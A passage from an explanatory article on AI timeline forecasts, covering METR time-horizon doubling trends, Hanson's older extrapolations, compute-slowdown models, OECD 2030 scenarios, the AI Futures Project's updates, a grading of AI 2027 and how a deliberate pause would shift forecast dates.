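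METR estimated both the 89-day and the seven-month doubling times. Steady doublings every 89 days reach a working year a month earlier than doublings that start at four months and keep getting faster. Someone who expects steady progress can therefore have shorter timelines than someone who expects acceleration.

The three paths that start with a four-month doubling time are still close together after six months, in September 2026, with predicted horizons of 43, 45 and 47 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, reached about 40 hours on METR's newer tasks. METR's measurements are much too imprecise to tell 43 hours from 47, but the slowest of these paths reaches a horizon of one working year more than two and a half years after the fastest.

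If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/0.1, or 40 months. Progress would then reach every milestone, however distant, by July 2029 unless it hit a limit first.

A plateau makes a big difference only if its ceiling is close to the milestone or below it. Suppose horizons follow an S-curve that begins with four-month doublings. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, they reach a working year after 32 months, only four months later than if they had kept doubling at that rate. With a ceiling of 2,100 hours, they take 45 months, and with a ceiling of 1,900 hours, they never reach it.

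### Which tasks count?

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check. It suggests that the horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. OpenAI's published success rates imply an even shorter horizon for its own research tasks, about 2.2 hours in October 2026.

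The next table assumes four-month doublings for every kind of task, so only the starting points differ.

| Kind of task | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|
| Software tasks that are easy to check | early 2027 |
| METR's tasks | July 2028 |
| Typical tasks at AI companies, by Redwood Research's estimate | around the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | January 2030 |

These dates span about three years, slightly more than the five paths did for METR's tasks. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks has been doubling about every five months, which would move the last date to late 2030.

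Requiring more reliable work also delays the date. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours. Reaching a working year from there takes nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach that horizon in March 2029, eight months later than at 50% success.

Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to a milestone such as automating AI research. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons would reach about six months by early 2028 if the fast trend continued, though it predicted that the trend would slow. It said a six-month horizon would probably be enough to roughly double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models twice as fast in October 2026, when the best public model had a horizon of about a working week. If METR is right, the pace doubled at about 1/25 of the six-month horizon.

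The doubling time can change as quickly as the milestone. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a 170-day doubling time to project that AI would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2029. Its author thought AI research might speed up substantially at about that point, but was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation. The same calculation gives the beginning of 2028 if it starts from Mythos Preview's four hours and uses a four-month doubling time.

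### Why did experts once expect AI to take centuries?

Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) proposed a way to extrapolate that gives much longer timelines. Hanson had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference in his old field. He guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

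If progress continues at the same pace, then

years left = years so far / fraction covered − years so far

At a steady pace, a field that has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years needs another 380 years, and one that has covered 10% needs another 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

He kept collecting answers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning, said 5%. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the research group AI Impacts, combined about 15 of these answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

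A larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 gave a very different result. The same calculation, applied to 107 responses, gave a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. Experience explains part of the gap. The median was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their field and 142 years for the eight with at least twenty. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so people with long careers averaged it with slower decades. Newcomers may also have overestimated the progress they had seen.

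The estimates of progress also clashed with experts' own forecasts. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) points out that experts asked for a date usually gave one thirty or forty years away, while the estimates implied centuries.

The result depends on what "5% of the way" means. Seven years after GPT-2 came out in 2019, Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon was 0.8% of a working year. At that average linear rate, the horizon would take almost 900 more years to reach a full working year, but if it doubled every four months, it would take 28 months. Early exponential progress always looks tiny compared with the goal, yet a quantity at 5% of its goal needs fewer than five more doublings to reach it.

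A linear forecast can also give an early date when it uses another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 points on the index, so the seven doublings needed to reach a working year correspond to about 35 points. The index has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate the horizon would reach a working year in 30 months, around September 2028.

Hanson's extrapolation has already failed badly in some areas. By his method, AI in 2012 was nearly four centuries from human-level analogical reasoning. AI systems now score 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test one form of this reasoning. Four of the nine respondents who commented to Hanson on the pace of progress said it was increasing, and three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016, as neural networks were becoming the dominant approach.

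The method may still hold for the slowest fields. In 2014, Aaron Dollar told Hanson that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, though he had noticed acceleration. If a milestone requires human-level skill in every field, including physical work, its date depends on the slowest field. AI Impacts assumed instead that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. The long-run average could also become a better guide again if the recent pace depends on growth in computing that companies cannot sustain.

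### What if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much later AI would reach various horizons if companies could not keep expanding their computing power so quickly. In their model, computing power improves AI in two ways. Companies use some of it to train larger models and some to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both uses grow more slowly, algorithms and horizons do too:

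future growth of horizons = future growth of compute × (past growth of horizons / past growth of compute)

If compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double. A seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

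They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of AI models. Within each family, horizons rose with training compute roughly as predicted, over about four orders of magnitude. But growth levelled off somewhat among the largest AI models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

Their dates no longer match METR's measurements, because they started from the seven-month trend and horizons have since grown much faster. If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown would still delay later milestones. If the doubling time went from four months to eight at the end of 2028, the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach a working year in early 2031, a year later than in the table above.

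A return to slower growth would not undo the recent gains. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would. Every later milestone would therefore arrive about two years earlier, even if growth then returned permanently to the old pace.

Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that experiments are the only bottleneck in finding better algorithms. This rules out an acceleration in which AI systems improve AI on a fixed stock of chips. Their forecast is a reasonable guide for someone who already thinks r, the returns to research effort, is too low or experiments too scarce for such an acceleration, but it isn't evidence for that view.

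### Four scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each comes with a historical comparison.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
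| Progress slows | Longer computer tasks as a useful assistant, with some memory but little ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with people setting the overall direction | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals that AI can revise itself | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

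The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. It published them in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and the lowest now looks harder to defend. Astra can already complete tasks that take a person a working week. But the scenarios differ largely in memory, learning on the job and dealing with other people, which METR's horizons do not measure. An AI with very long horizons on software tasks could still fit the description of a useful assistant.

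Some of the report's trend lines are out of date for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues extended a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and expected AI to complete several-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2027. Mythos Preview did so in spring 2026.

They also cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from AI forecasting experts was 20%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds, said 8%, or 18% if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. That pace would be a threefold speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of about twofold at Anthropic.

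AI also becomes capable of a task before it is widely used for it. Bengio and colleagues note that a medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals.

### Current forecasts and their assumptions

The AI Futures Project has the earliest prominent forecast. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in development.

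The group's dates have moved a long way within a year. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that its December 2025 model put the "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029.

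METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change in November. It implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
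| A straight line through recent progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Recent growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trends in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |

The straight line gives 2027 even without any further speed-up from automation. These forecasters do expect acceleration, but their early date depends more on how close they think AI already is to doing research alone.

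Several of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times and the group would have had little reason to change its dates. The trends could also change. Staff estimates of productivity are unreliable, and the last parts of research to automate may be the hardest.

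*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. It is unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should steepen as models improve. Lifland et al. therefore began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead. This replaces a guess about task length with a guess about productivity, which is also hard to measure.

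Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but not the conclusion. He argues that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. To become better than experts in every other field, AI may also need data from those fields, which faster AI research would not automatically supply. METR's report gives no reason for someone who expected progress to stall there to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks growth in computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. That would fit Whitfill and colleagues' model, and would make the faster pace more vulnerable to a chip shortage.

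Others have timelines closer to the AI Futures Project's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about AI generally think the most extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

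Broader groups gave later dates, though all of them answered before METR's November report. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median in late July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Metaculus requires the general system to do robotics tasks, such as assembling a model car, so an AI that does all office work could still fail to qualify.

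The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation in which AI lags could delay the date by years.

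In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers directly when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 2056, the same date implied by their estimates of past progress. Other ways of asking in the same survey gave less consistent answers.

The 2027 and 2050 dates therefore differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Doing AI research better than humans is a narrower goal than outperforming most professionals in every office job. Getting from the first to the second might take only months if AI-driven research accelerates, but it could take decades if every field needs its own data and experience.

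### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at newer data.

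In the scenario, the best AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's published curve, but that curve contained an error, and the growth was 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve.

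In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of that speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing and staff to push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without that adjustment, 75% of the scenario's speed would put it between the second half of 2027 and late 2028.

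The 65% average hides the most important shortfall, which is in how much AI sped up software research. The *AI 2027* team itself estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the team replied in a comment that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's projection.

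By November, AI's contribution to the pace of progress had gone from the scenario's weakest prediction to its strongest. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, or one of the estimates is badly wrong. The two estimates also use different methods, which may explain some of the change. *AI 2027*'s record is good enough to take its authors' forecasts seriously, but it gives little support to predicting a particular year.

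### How would a pause change the dates?

A deliberate pause would delay progress on any of these paths. If all frontier research stopped for a year and then resumed where it had left off, every later date in the first table would slip by a year. In practice, companies would probably keep installing chips during the pause, which would make progress faster afterwards.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for the period between an Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts in every field. He assumes that the period would last 18 months at full speed, that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research. He presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates.

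If development pauses for two years at the start of that period, computing power grows 16-fold in the meantime, so research restarts four times as fast. Under Gan's assumptions, the work that would have taken 18 months then takes about six and a half months. The whole period lasts about 30 months instead of 18, so the two-year pause delays its end by only a year. The delay would be longer if companies bought fewer chips during the pause.

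The timing of a pause matters most if progress accelerates. In Gan's example, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from the Automated Coder to the final milestone and only three more to finish. A government that waited for the halfway point would have only those three months to act.

Keeping rivals in an agreement is another difficulty. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan points out that as chips accumulate, a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up or pull ahead faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In his main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, still well short of the plan's five-year pause.

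Forecasts differ in whether they account for a deliberate slowdown, which makes their dates harder to compare. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 leaves out any substantial deliberate slowdown. Metaculus asks its forecasters when the event will actually happen, so they have to allow for one.
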